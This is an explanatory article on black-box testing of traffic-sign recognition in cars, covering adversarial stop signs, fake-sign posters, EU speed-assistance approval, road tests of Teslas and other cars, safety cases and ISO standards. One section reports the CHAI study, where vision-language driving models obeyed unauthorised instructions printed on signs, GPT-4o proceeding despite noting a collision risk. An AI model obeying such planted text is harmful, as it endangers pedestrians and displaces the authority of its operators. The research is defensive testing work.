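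The three cars store the sign with its location and delete it only after passing that location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking, by contrast, typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds after it is no longer detected. Storing the location makes sense for drivers because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view, and a new speed limit starts at the sign, however early the camera detects it.

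With this kind of memory, one clear view can decide the result. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent recognition at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while faking a sign takes only one false detection.

Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability p. Then

probability of hiding the sign = pᵐ,

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

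The table shows the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |

Successive frames are correlated, like the 30 GTSRB images of one sign. A sign that misleads the network at 20 metres will probably also mislead it at 19. If all ten moments always had the same result, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time in the last row. With partial correlation, hiding would succeed between 35% and 90% of the time, and faking between 90% and almost 100%. Faking is never harder than hiding in this model, but the gap may be much smaller than the table shows.

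### Estimating the effect of memory from single frames

Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas to estimate how an altered sign would affect a car with memory, without needing the car. They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches of road and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack succeeds on each. If the car travels at speed v and needs t seconds to store a sign, a distance d contains m = d / (v × t) moments. Their estimates are

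hiding = Π fᵢ^(m/n), faking = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n),

where Π means that the terms for all stretches are multiplied together. Suppose an altered sign never misleads the network on the first half of the approach and always does on the second half. Its average success over all frames is 50%, but the formulas give 0% for hiding and 100% for faking.

The method accounts for success rates that change with distance, but it multiplies the probabilities for each stretch as if the results were independent. It may therefore underestimate how often hiding succeeds and overestimate how often faking does.

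The team applied it to stop signs that they had made with full access to the tested network.

| Hiding method | Average over all frames | Worst 5-metre stretch | Estimate for a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers detections from earlier frames could use those last few metres to detect the sign.

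The estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The three cars stored signs that were in view for one second, the shortest time tested, so t could be lower. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second, but about 2% if t is half a second.

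Memory can also reverse a comparison between two attacks. SIB has one version that hides stop signs and another that fakes them. When the attacker had full access to the network, hiding succeeded about three times as often as faking, measured frame by frame. But for a car with memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On networks the attack was not made for, these estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

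### What classifier results mean for a car

Wang and colleagues say memory may be a major reason why so few altered signs worked on the cars. When they tried the hiding methods on six other research networks, the average success rate over all frames was 39.1%. Taking memory into account lowered the estimate to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% they measured on the cars.

The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. C1 recognised all six altered stop signs without such memory, while C2, which has it, was the only car that missed any. Another possibility is that the altered signs seldom misled the cars' networks even in single frames, because those networks differ too much from the surrogates. A tester who sees only the dashboard icon can't tell which explanation is right.

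A success rate measured on a research network can overstate or understate the risk to a production car. FTE's published rate of 89.8% greatly overstated the risk to these four cars. RP2's 18.9% understated the risk to C2, which missed one of the RP2 stop signs on every pass. A low rate per frame can be especially misleading for fake signs, since a single detection may be enough for the attack to succeed.

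The effect of memory on misread signs is still unclear. If a car stores its first reading and ignores later ones, it will keep treating a 30 sign misread from far away as an 80, even if it reads every closer frame correctly. If later readings replace earlier ones, the car will use its reading from the frames closest to the sign. Wang and colleagues explained both possibilities but did not test which one the cars use. A tester could find out by showing a parked car one speed limit sign, replacing it with another and then driving past.

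### Fake signs shown to production cars

Many recent studies of physical signs still don't involve a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs by photographing A4 prints from several distances and angles, much as Lu and colleagues did eight years earlier. The alterations were designed for GTSRB-CNN, one of the two networks that Pavlitska and colleagues found unusually easy to mislead. The results add little to what was known about production cars.

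In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested production cars and tried to fake signs rather than hide them. They used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people don't, and printed them as posters 60 centimetres wide. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine signs.

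They first filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and ran a research detector on the video. The detector reported a 5 km/h speed limit in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. For fake stop signs, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine but 47.8% at night.

They then drove two cars from leading brands past the posters ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon. The posters imitated a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign and stood in front of the car or to one side. An observer in the back seat watched the cars' displays, which showed the false sign on 97% of passes. The team moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory, so an earlier detection should not have affected the next run.

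This result fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but it doesn't show that memory is the reason. The fake speed limit already misled the research detector in nearly every frame, so it might have worked just as well on a car without memory. Two of the seven researchers had also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, so another group still needs to confirm the result. The paper doesn't name the cars, and the observer recorded only what the cars displayed.

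Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether a car would act on a fake sign. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for fakes made with older methods, because it recognised them only from close up, when it was too late to react. A single detection may therefore be enough to put a false icon on a display, but to make a car brake it must come early enough.

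Every image in GTSRB contains a sign, so testers need a separate set of ordinary roadside objects to measure this kind of failure.

### Driving models that follow written instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and answers in words. It can read any text in view, including text that isn't on an official sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model would follow a driving instruction that a third party had put on a sign.

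They tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, using only their outputs. For the road test, they took recorded street scenes from the public nuScenes collection and digitally added signs. The program asked the model questions about what the car's six cameras showed, then asked what the car should do. In a typical scene, pedestrians were on a crossing and the correct answer was to brake.

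The team also tested printed signs with a miniature robot car. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The team put the sign on the second robot or beside the route, photographed the scene with the first robot's camera in different positions and light, and gave the photographs to the model. The table shows how often each model chose the action the sign was meant to cause. The team had not used the road scenes when designing the signs.

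| Setting | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded road scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Recorded road scenes | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

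Even without the sign, InternVL2.5 chose the unwanted action in a third of the road scenes. Adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is easier to mislead because it reads text better.

In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. In a separate flight simulation, a drone had to land on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the team put a sign on the other roof marking it as safe for landing. It then chose the roof with debris in 92% of runs.

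The evidence about real cars is weak. The road scenes were recordings, so the model's answer could not affect what happened next. The robot car results are counts of commands given in response to photographs, not of collisions. Both models date from 2024, and neither was trained specifically for driving. Burbano and colleagues doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

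Unlike a model that misreads a stop sign, the model here reads the text correctly but follows an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. A classifier that can only choose among 43 kinds of sign can't make this mistake because it can't output the instruction. Ignoring all other text would prevent the mistake in a vision-language model too, but the car would then also ignore a road worker holding up a handwritten sign.

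A tester can check for this failure with a metamorphic test. The tester adds a sign with an unauthorised instruction to a scene where the car must brake for pedestrians, and checks that the model still chooses to brake. The tester also needs scenes where the car should follow a handwritten sign, because a model that ignored all text would pass the first test.

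## What do road tests of finished cars measure?

In a road test, the black box is the whole car. The inputs are real roads with their signs, traffic and light, and the output is the speed limit on the dashboard or the speed the car sets. Nobody alters the signs, unlike in most of the car tests described so far. The tester compares the displayed limit with the legal one. The score depends on whether the tester counts kilometres, changes of limit or stretches of road.

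New cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since July 2024, the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports. An ISA system works out the current speed limit from a camera, a digital map or both. It displays the limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

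### The EU approval test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests a system must pass before approval. Three of them check whether it identifies the correct speed limit.

1. The car drives past at least three different signs that show a number, including ordinary and electronic ones. The car's map must not contain their positions, because the test should show whether the system notices temporary signs at roadworks. The car must display each limit no later than two seconds after it passes the sign.
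2. The car drives past at least three signs that change the limit without stating a new number, such as a crossed-out limit. It again has two seconds, but the manufacturer may use results from the road drive instead.
3. The car drives 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways must each make up at least 25% of the distance, and at least 15% must be in darkness.

The score for the road drive is

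distance driven with the correct limit / total distance × 100%.

The car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road.

Press reports tend to treat these tests as one. The British magazine Auto Express, in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, lists the 90% score and the two seconds together, as if both applied to the long drive. On that drive, the testers check only that the limit changes at "a reasonable distance" from the right place.

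The thresholds allow many short errors. If 100 km of the drive is in towns, the car may show the wrong limit for 20 km of it. A 30 km/h zone outside a school might be 200 metres long, so the car could get 100 such zones wrong and still pass. A weak system could also pass the sign tests. If it misreads one sign in ten and its errors are independent, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of reading three signs correctly.

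The requirements also apply only in fairly good conditions, with undamaged, uncovered signs and no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. Approval therefore provides some evidence about performance in darkness, but little about the other conditions researchers add to their test images, such as bad weather, dirt and stickers. The European Commission justifies the modest demands in the regulation's preamble, where it describes ISA as a best-effort aid and makes the driver responsible for obeying the limit in every case.

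### One drive, two scores

The table describes an invented 20 km loop in which each stretch begins with a change of speed limit. It shows how a car can score well when measured by distance but badly when measured at the changes of limit.

| Stretch | Length | Correct limit | Displayed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9.0 km | 120 | 120 |
| Slip road | 0.6 km | 70 | 70 |
| Country road | 4.0 km | 90 | 90 |
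| Roadworks | 1.4 km | 50 | **90** |
| Country road | 2.4 km | 90 | 90 |
| Town | 1.2 km | 50 | 50 |
| School street | 0.4 km | 30 | **50** |
| Town | 1.0 km | 50 | 50 |

The car shows the wrong limit for 1.8 km, so its distance-based score is 18.2 ÷ 20, or 91%. It shows the correct limit after six of the eight changes, so its event-based score is 75%. Both mistakes occur where people may be standing on or near the road.

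Even the 75% overstates how well the car reads signs, because two of the six successes are not evidence that it can read them. The car ignored the roadworks sign and kept displaying 90, so its display was correct when the limit returned to 90. The same happened after the school street.

An event-based score also needs a stated time allowance. Suppose another car detects every new limit on this loop, but 100 metres late each time. It has the wrong limit for a total of 0.8 km, so it scores 96% by distance. If the allowance is two seconds, it fails all eight changes, because even at 120 km/h a car covers only 67 metres in that time.

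### Thatcham's three cars

In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, compared the two ways of scoring. According to Auto Express, Thatcham's team drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) in more than three weeks, and recorded whether each car showed the correct speed limit whenever the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
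|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Measured by distance, the Tesla and the BMW are almost equal, but at changes of limit the Tesla was wrong nearly twice as often (17.4% of the time compared with 9.7%). The MG would pass the EU's 90% threshold on these roads although it got about a quarter of the changes wrong. A car can show a wrong limit because it failed to read a sign, because the map was wrong, or because it displayed a correct reading too late. The result therefore doesn't support the magazine's headline, which implies that the MG failed to read a quarter of the signs.

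Dividing the two error rates gives a rough idea of how far the cars drove with each error. If every error began at a change of limit, the MG showed the wrong limit after each failed change for 8.7 ÷ 25.7, or about a third, of the average distance between changes. The fraction is about a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. On roads where the limit changes every 2 km, that would be roughly 680 metres for the MG, 330 for the BMW and 230 for the Tesla. The Tesla's figure may be lower because it corrected itself sooner or because its errors fell on shorter stretches.

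Neither score measures how far the displayed limit was from the correct one. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph in either direction, while the BMW's were much larger. The BMW may therefore have made the most dangerous errors, even though it made the fewest.

The testers also saw limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times, none of which is a legal limit in the UK. A false limit is a nuisance if the car only displays it, but some cars also use the detected limit to control their speed. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol from the body that gives cars safety star ratings, covers cruise control that does this, in some cars without asking the driver. A car with such a system might brake hard for a falsely detected limit of 5 mph.

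Al-Ani suggested requiring a car to get at least 90% of changes right. Of the three, only the BMW would pass, by 0.3 percentage points. That margin is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, which would be about 0.8 points either way even with 5,000 changes. Thatcham also tested only one car of each model.

Autocar reports in *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* that Euro NCAP's consumer ratings had not distinguished between these cars, calling the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which it rated together with the i5. Euro NCAP is now introducing drives of around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries for every car it tests, with sensors that record how the car responds to signs.

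### Tesla's supervised system in Brussels

A displayed limit matters more when the car chooses its own speed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026, and Belgium and other countries followed.

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system from the afternoon of 20 July to the morning of 22 July, according to The Brussels Times article *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. A Czech report, Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, describes the design. The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather. It made 59 passes over 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels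 region, driving some more than once, but counted results by stretch. It used the standard driving mode and set the permitted excess over the detected limit to zero.

| Type of road | Stretches tested | Car exceeded the limit | Wrong limit on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches | 29 | 16 (55%) | about 90% |
| Residential zones, 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | about two thirds |
| Cycle streets, 30 km/h | 6 | – | all 6 |

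Johanna.be recorded the car's highest speed on each stretch where it exceeded 30 km/h, and these peaks averaged 44 km/h, according to Auto.cz. Several reports instead call 44 km/h the car's average speed. The group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites the World Health Organization for the claim that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die in a collision at 44 km/h as in one at 30 km/h. That comparison assumes the car hits the pedestrian at its peak speed, without braking first.

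In many cases the car read the sign correctly. Its screen briefly showed the 30 sign, then showed 50 km/h as the limit in force, and the car accelerated accordingly. The wrong limit appeared on about 26 of the 29 stretches, but the car exceeded the correct limit on only 16. A tester who measured only speed would therefore have missed the error on at least ten stretches, where traffic perhaps held the car back.

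The system tried several times to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to do so, and the supervising driver had to stop some of the attempts. The group also found that the car generally behaved cautiously and courteously towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them early, but judged that this did not make up for the speeding.

Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and the Flemish transport ministry on 7 September and asked them to reconsider their approvals. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters story, gives their replies. RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring and that conclusions about a vehicle system require a thorough evaluation of all relevant information. A spokesperson for the Flemish ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said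 that the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Earlier in September it had published its own study, reporting that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Both findings could be true, since a car that keeps pace with traffic in a 30 km/h zone may well be speeding.

The regulators had their own evidence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs. *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla had completed 5,000 km of required tests on Belgian roads, more than twelve times the distance Johanna.be drove. But distance alone does not show how many short low-speed zones the cars passed through.

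### Finding the part that failed

Testers cannot tell from a wrong dashboard icon alone which part of the car caused it. Several faults could make a car display 50 in a 30 km/h zone, and each requires a different check.

| Possible cause | What a tester could do |
|---|---|
| The camera had no clear view of the sign | Repeat the drive in better light and without traffic ahead |
| The classifier read the 30 as a 50 | Show the car the same sign in another place |
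| The map contained an old limit of 50 | Repeat the drive after a map update |
| The program dropped a correct reading too soon | Record exactly where and when the display changes |

In Brussels, the Tesla's screen helped locate the fault, because it showed both the sign the car had just read and the limit it then applied. When the screen showed 30 first, the camera and classifier had read the sign correctly, and the fault was in a later stage. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that the display changed to 50 a few seconds later, although the car had passed no new sign.

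Where the display changes could narrow down the cause further. If it always changes after the same number of seconds, whatever the car's speed, the program probably discards readings after a fixed time. If it changes at the same spot on every pass, the map is a more likely cause. A change at the first junction would suggest a mistake about the rules. In Belgium an ordinary speed limit sign applies only as far as the next junction, but a zone sign applies until an end-of-zone sign. A program that treated every 30 sign as an ordinary one would return to 50 too early.

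The speeding could also be partly deliberate. Tesla states in the exemption requests listed in its *Article 39* that FSD will in certain cases exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. The testers had switched off Contextual Max Speed, a setting that appears to control this behaviour. Even if the behaviour were still active, it would explain the car's speed but not the wrong number on the screen.

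Comparing two cars on the same road helps to rule out a fault in the signs. Autoblog.nl reports that the sign reader in a Citroën C3 displayed 30 correctly on the same stretches, so the signs were evidently readable. This doesn't show that the Citroën has the better system overall. A car that keeps displaying the last limit it detected would correctly show 30 in every clearly marked 30 zone, but if it missed the sign at the end of the zone, it would go on showing 30.

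The EU's test with numerical signs is designed to separate some of these causes. Its signs are not in the car's map, so the car has to detect them with its camera or another live source. If a car passes that test but shows wrong limits on the long drive, the most likely causes are the map and the program that combines map and camera data.

### Failures that image tests miss

A test on cropped photographs would have counted many of the Brussels readings as successes, because the classifier's output was "30". GTSRB does not measure what the car does in the next few seconds, or whether it detects the end of a speed limit or ignores a sign meant for the slip road.

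Some of these failures involve information that a picture of the sign doesn't contain. In a 100-day trial of FSD on Australian roads, the car had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). Even if a classifier reads such a sign perfectly, the car still needs to know the time of day and whether it is a school day.

A road test also includes the driver. Al-Ani told Auto Express that people turn speed assistance off because it is inaccurate, and that a system can't prevent accidents when it is off. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report how much drivers use ISA and how often they override the limits it detects, which a test of a classifier could not measure.

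This realism makes a road test hard to repeat and limits how many results it yields. The sun, the traffic and the car's position in its lane differ on every drive, whereas a tester can submit the same photograph to a classifier a thousand times. The Brussels test covered 47 stretches of road and lasted 41 hours from start to finish, while a computer that classifies 25 photographs a second can classify 47 in about two seconds.

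### The route and the software version

The same car can score differently on different routes. Adding 20 km of motorway to the invented loop, with no further changes of speed limit, would raise the distance-based score from 91% to 95.5% but leave the event-based score at 75%. On a route with only school streets and roadworks, both scores would be zero.

The same effect makes the two studies of Teslas hard to compare. The Model Y in Thatcham's test showed the correct limit for nearly 98% of the distance, while the Model 3 in Brussels showed the wrong one on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. The cars, countries and software differed, and so did the routes. Thatcham drove on a wide variety of roads, while Johanna.be looked for low-speed zones because it cares about the people who walk and cycle there. Its 90% figure is evidence of a serious weakness in those zones around Brussels, but it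 is not an estimate of how often a Tesla shows the wrong limit in Belgium.

In the EU approval test, the manufacturer, the testers and the authority agree on the outline of the route in advance. The regulation rules out extreme routes, but a manufacturer that knows where the car will drive could check its map of those roads with special care. Revealing the route only on the day of the test would prevent this.

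Updates can make a result out of date within weeks. Johanna.be tested FSD version 14.2.2.6, and its figures apply only to that version and to the map the car had in July. An update could correct the map for the 29 tested stretches but leave the same fault in thousands of other streets. A second test would therefore need new stretches, just as a retrained classifier needs new test images.

A car's performance can get worse over time as well as better. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to keep ISA accurate for at least 14 years and to offer map updates at least once a year, but the updates must be free only for the first seven years. An owner who does not pay for updates after that will drive with an increasingly outdated map as road authorities change speed limits, and a test of a new car cannot show how well ISA works with an outdated map.

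## What can black-box test results contribute to a safety case?

No single test covers everything that affects a car's safety, so engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case contains claims about what should be true, measurements and records as evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. Because each step is written down, a regulator or an independent assessor can challenge it separately.

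### A short case for a speed-limit reader

Suppose a car's cruise control adopts the speed limit its camera reads. The most serious hazard is that the camera misreads a 30 km/h sign as a higher limit and the car accelerates past a school. The manufacturer claims that this happens at no more than one in a million 30 km/h signs.

The argument sets requirements for two parts of the car. The sign reader may mistake at most one 30 sign in 10,000 for a higher limit, and a comparison with the digital map must catch 99 out of 100 of those mistakes. If both requirements are met, the error gets through for at most one 30 sign in a million (1/10,000 × 1/100). The table lists the steps of this invented case.

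| Step in the argument | Can black-box tests support it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a 30 as a higher limit is the main hazard | Partly, by showing which signs the reader confuses | Analysis of what the car does with each reading |
| One misreading in 10,000 is rare enough | No | Accident data and the reliability of the map check |
| The reader meets that rate | Yes, with about 30,000 independent 30 signs and no such error | Checks that the labels are correct |
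| The test signs represent the roads where the car will drive | No | Traffic and weather data, and records of where and when the photographs were taken |
| The developer did not train the network on the test signs | No | Records of the training data |
| Nobody planted a trigger in the network | No | Development records and inspection of the weights |
| The map check catches 99 of 100 misreadings | Yes, if the tester can make the camera misread signs | Records of map updates |
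| The error rate stays this low in use | Only for the version and conditions tested | Monitoring of cars on the road |

Black-box test results support the measured error rate, but that rate means little without the other steps in the safety argument. For example, if the developer trained the network on the test signs, 30,000 tests without an error may only show that the network has memorized those signs.

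The multiplication also assumes that the map is equally useful at every sign. Suppose 5% of the 30 signs are temporary ones at roadworks. The map still has the old limit there, so in the worst case checking against it catches no misreadings of these signs. The share of misreadings that get through is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 6% instead of 1%, and the car makes the dangerous error at six signs in a million.

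The manufacturer could require a classifier that misreads at most one sign in 60,000. It would then have to test nearly 180,000 signs without a failure, instead of 30,000. The manufacturer could also make the car wait for the driver to confirm a new limit before speeding up. This would prevent a misread sign from making the car accelerate on its own, without improving the classifier, but the car would still not slow down for a 30 sign that it had misread.

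### What the standards ask for

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken chip or a programming fault. But a sign classifier can misread a sign without any such malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Its introduction lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause, and notes that such causes are relevant to machine learning.

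ISO 21448 has separate chapters on known hazardous scenarios and on the risk from unknown ones. Tests with rain, dirt or low sun fit the first chapter because the tester has already thought of the condition. Long road drives can help with the second. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A misread stop sign may therefore belong under ISO 21448 if dirt caused the error and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker's sticker did, even if the camera image is nearly the same.

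ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both car standards to AI. It gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, which is in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the car. It sets no general pass mark. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. It has chapters on training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in use, so test results are only one of several kinds of evidence.

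A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own thresholds. Berghoff and colleagues called in 2021 for concrete test criteria and compulsory checks, which would leave less to the manufacturer's judgement.

A third group of documents, ISO/IEC 24029, describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in any industry. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is an overview of existing methods. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal proofs, most of which need the network's weights. The third part, on statistical methods, is the closest to black-box testing, but it was still a draft in mid-2026.

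| Document | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards without a fault | Valid, but ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and has registered a second edition as a project |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Valid, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Overview of robustness methods | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Formal methods | Published |
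| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft on which ISO members finished voting in April 2026 |

The EU AI Act affects cars only indirectly. In the version adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles, which already have their own EU approval system, known as type approval. But when the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and robustness. A car maker therefore has to prove robustness through type approval, and the current speed-assistance test, from 2021, predates the Act.

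### An audit against three requirements

In 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, researchers from the car-parts supplier ZF, the BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik tried to work out what an auditor should check. Their paper, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al.), derives 50 requirements from existing safety and security standards, grades each by ISO 26262's four risk levels, and tries out three of them on a traffic-sign classifier.

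The researchers chose sign recognition from ten driving functions mainly because it was simple and cheap to test. They rated its relevance to safety as low because the system in their example only shows signs to the driver. If it also helped control the car's speed, they thought it might fall into the lowest of the four risk levels.

The researchers trained the network themselves, using a standard design called ResNet-18 and the GTSRB photographs, so they had full access to it. They tried two worst cases for the first requirement.

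| Requirement | What they examined | Result | Is black-box access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain | Failed: about 79% correct, with more than 90% required | Yes |
| The same requirement | Images altered with a gradient-based attack | Failed: about 21% correct | No, the attack needs gradients |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Documents, code and the data | Passed | No |
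| The network's decisions can be explained | Heat maps for 60 images of each class | Passed | No |

The 90% threshold was only an illustration, and the researchers state that experts would have to justify the figure for a real car. The network fell clearly below the threshold. Even if all 30 images of a sign always gave the same result, so that the 2,580 images were worth only 86 independent ones, the upper limit on its accuracy would still be below 90%.

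The 79% isn't an estimate of accuracy on rainy German roads. The sample size, 2,580, is 43 × 60, so the sample probably contained 60 images of each class, and rare signs counted as much as common speed-limit signs. Alagarswamy and colleagues also say experts would need to check whether the simulated raindrops were realistic. For the attack, they give a limit of 0.3 but no distance measure, so the 21% is hard to compare with other results.

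The data requirement passed because the developers had divided the images into three separate sets before training. Separation alone isn't quite enough for GTSRB, where 30 nearly identical images can show the same sign. The researchers warn against putting images from one recorded scene into different sets, but they don't state how their split handled this, so an auditor needs the file lists to check.

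The third requirement was that the decision depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape. The test used Grad-CAM, a method that calculates from gradients which parts of an image influenced the output most. The resulting heat maps showed that the influential area was in the centre of the image. GTSRB photographs nearly always have the sign in the centre, so this is some evidence that the network ignored the background. It doesn't show that the network used the right details of the digits, and the same network failed in simulated rain.

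### Asking less of a single classifier

A manufacturer can also make the argument easier to support by relying less on any one reading. One way is to let several networks vote. Suppose three networks each misread 2% of signs, and the vote fails when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with a probability of

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%.

But some signs are hard for every network. The next table covers the case where a fixed share of each network's errors falls on signs that all three misread, and the other errors are independent.

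| Share of errors common to all three | Vote wrong | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.30% | 7 times |
| 50% | 1.03% | 2 times |
| All | 2.00% | None |

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* reports results for three real networks on half of the GTSRB test set. The counts of wrong images are calculated from the published accuracies. The last column counts the confusions rated most dangerous in the study.

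| Classifier | Accuracy | Wrong images out of 6,315 | Most dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | about 368 | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | about 166 | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | about 118 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | about 134 | 17 |
| Weighted vote on scores | 98.40% | about 101 | 11 |

If the three networks had made independent errors, at least two would have been wrong on about 19 images (0.31%). The majority vote misread about 134, seven times as many, and did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone. For a safety case, a tester therefore can't calculate a vote's error rate from the error rates of the individual networks, and has to measure it directly, which needs only black-box access.

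The weighted vote did better. It multiplies each network's scores by a weight, adds them up and chooses the class with the highest total. Networks that had made fewer dangerous errors on the other half of the test set received more weight, so EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the total weight and AlexNet 13%. The benefit is small and uncertain. Dangerous errors fell from 17 to 11 on the first split, but on a second random split of the same images the weighted vote made 14 and EfficientNetB0 alone made 16.

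Voting was also a weak defence against attack. The researchers altered the images with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps that follow the gradient. With each pixel value allowed to change by 0.03, the weighted vote's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 62.2%. A variant that weighted labels instead of scores had an accuracy of 60.7% under attack. On unaltered images, this variant had the same results as EfficientNetB0, probably because that network had more than half the weight and so always decided the vote. If so, the other two networks added only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy under attack, although they helped to cut the most dangerous errors from 62 to 48.

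#### Combining frames

A car can also combine several pictures of the same sign. In *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2022) classified the latest two or three images separately and passed all the probabilities to a second classifier, which made the final decision. With nine categories and three images, the second classifier receives 27 probabilities. It can learn, for example, that two moderately confident readings of the same category are more reliable than one confident reading of another.

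Atif and colleagues reported no errors on three collections. Accuracy improved most on a set of Italian signs that includes night and fog, rising from 96.03% to 100%. That test had only 123 image sequences, so even if they were all independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 / 123, or 2.4%. On GTSRB, single-image classifiers already scored 100%, because they had grouped the 43 classes into eight broad categories. GTSRB has eight speed limits plus other signs, so the limits can't all have their own category. The GTSRB result is therefore weak evidence about the most important hazard in the invented safety case.

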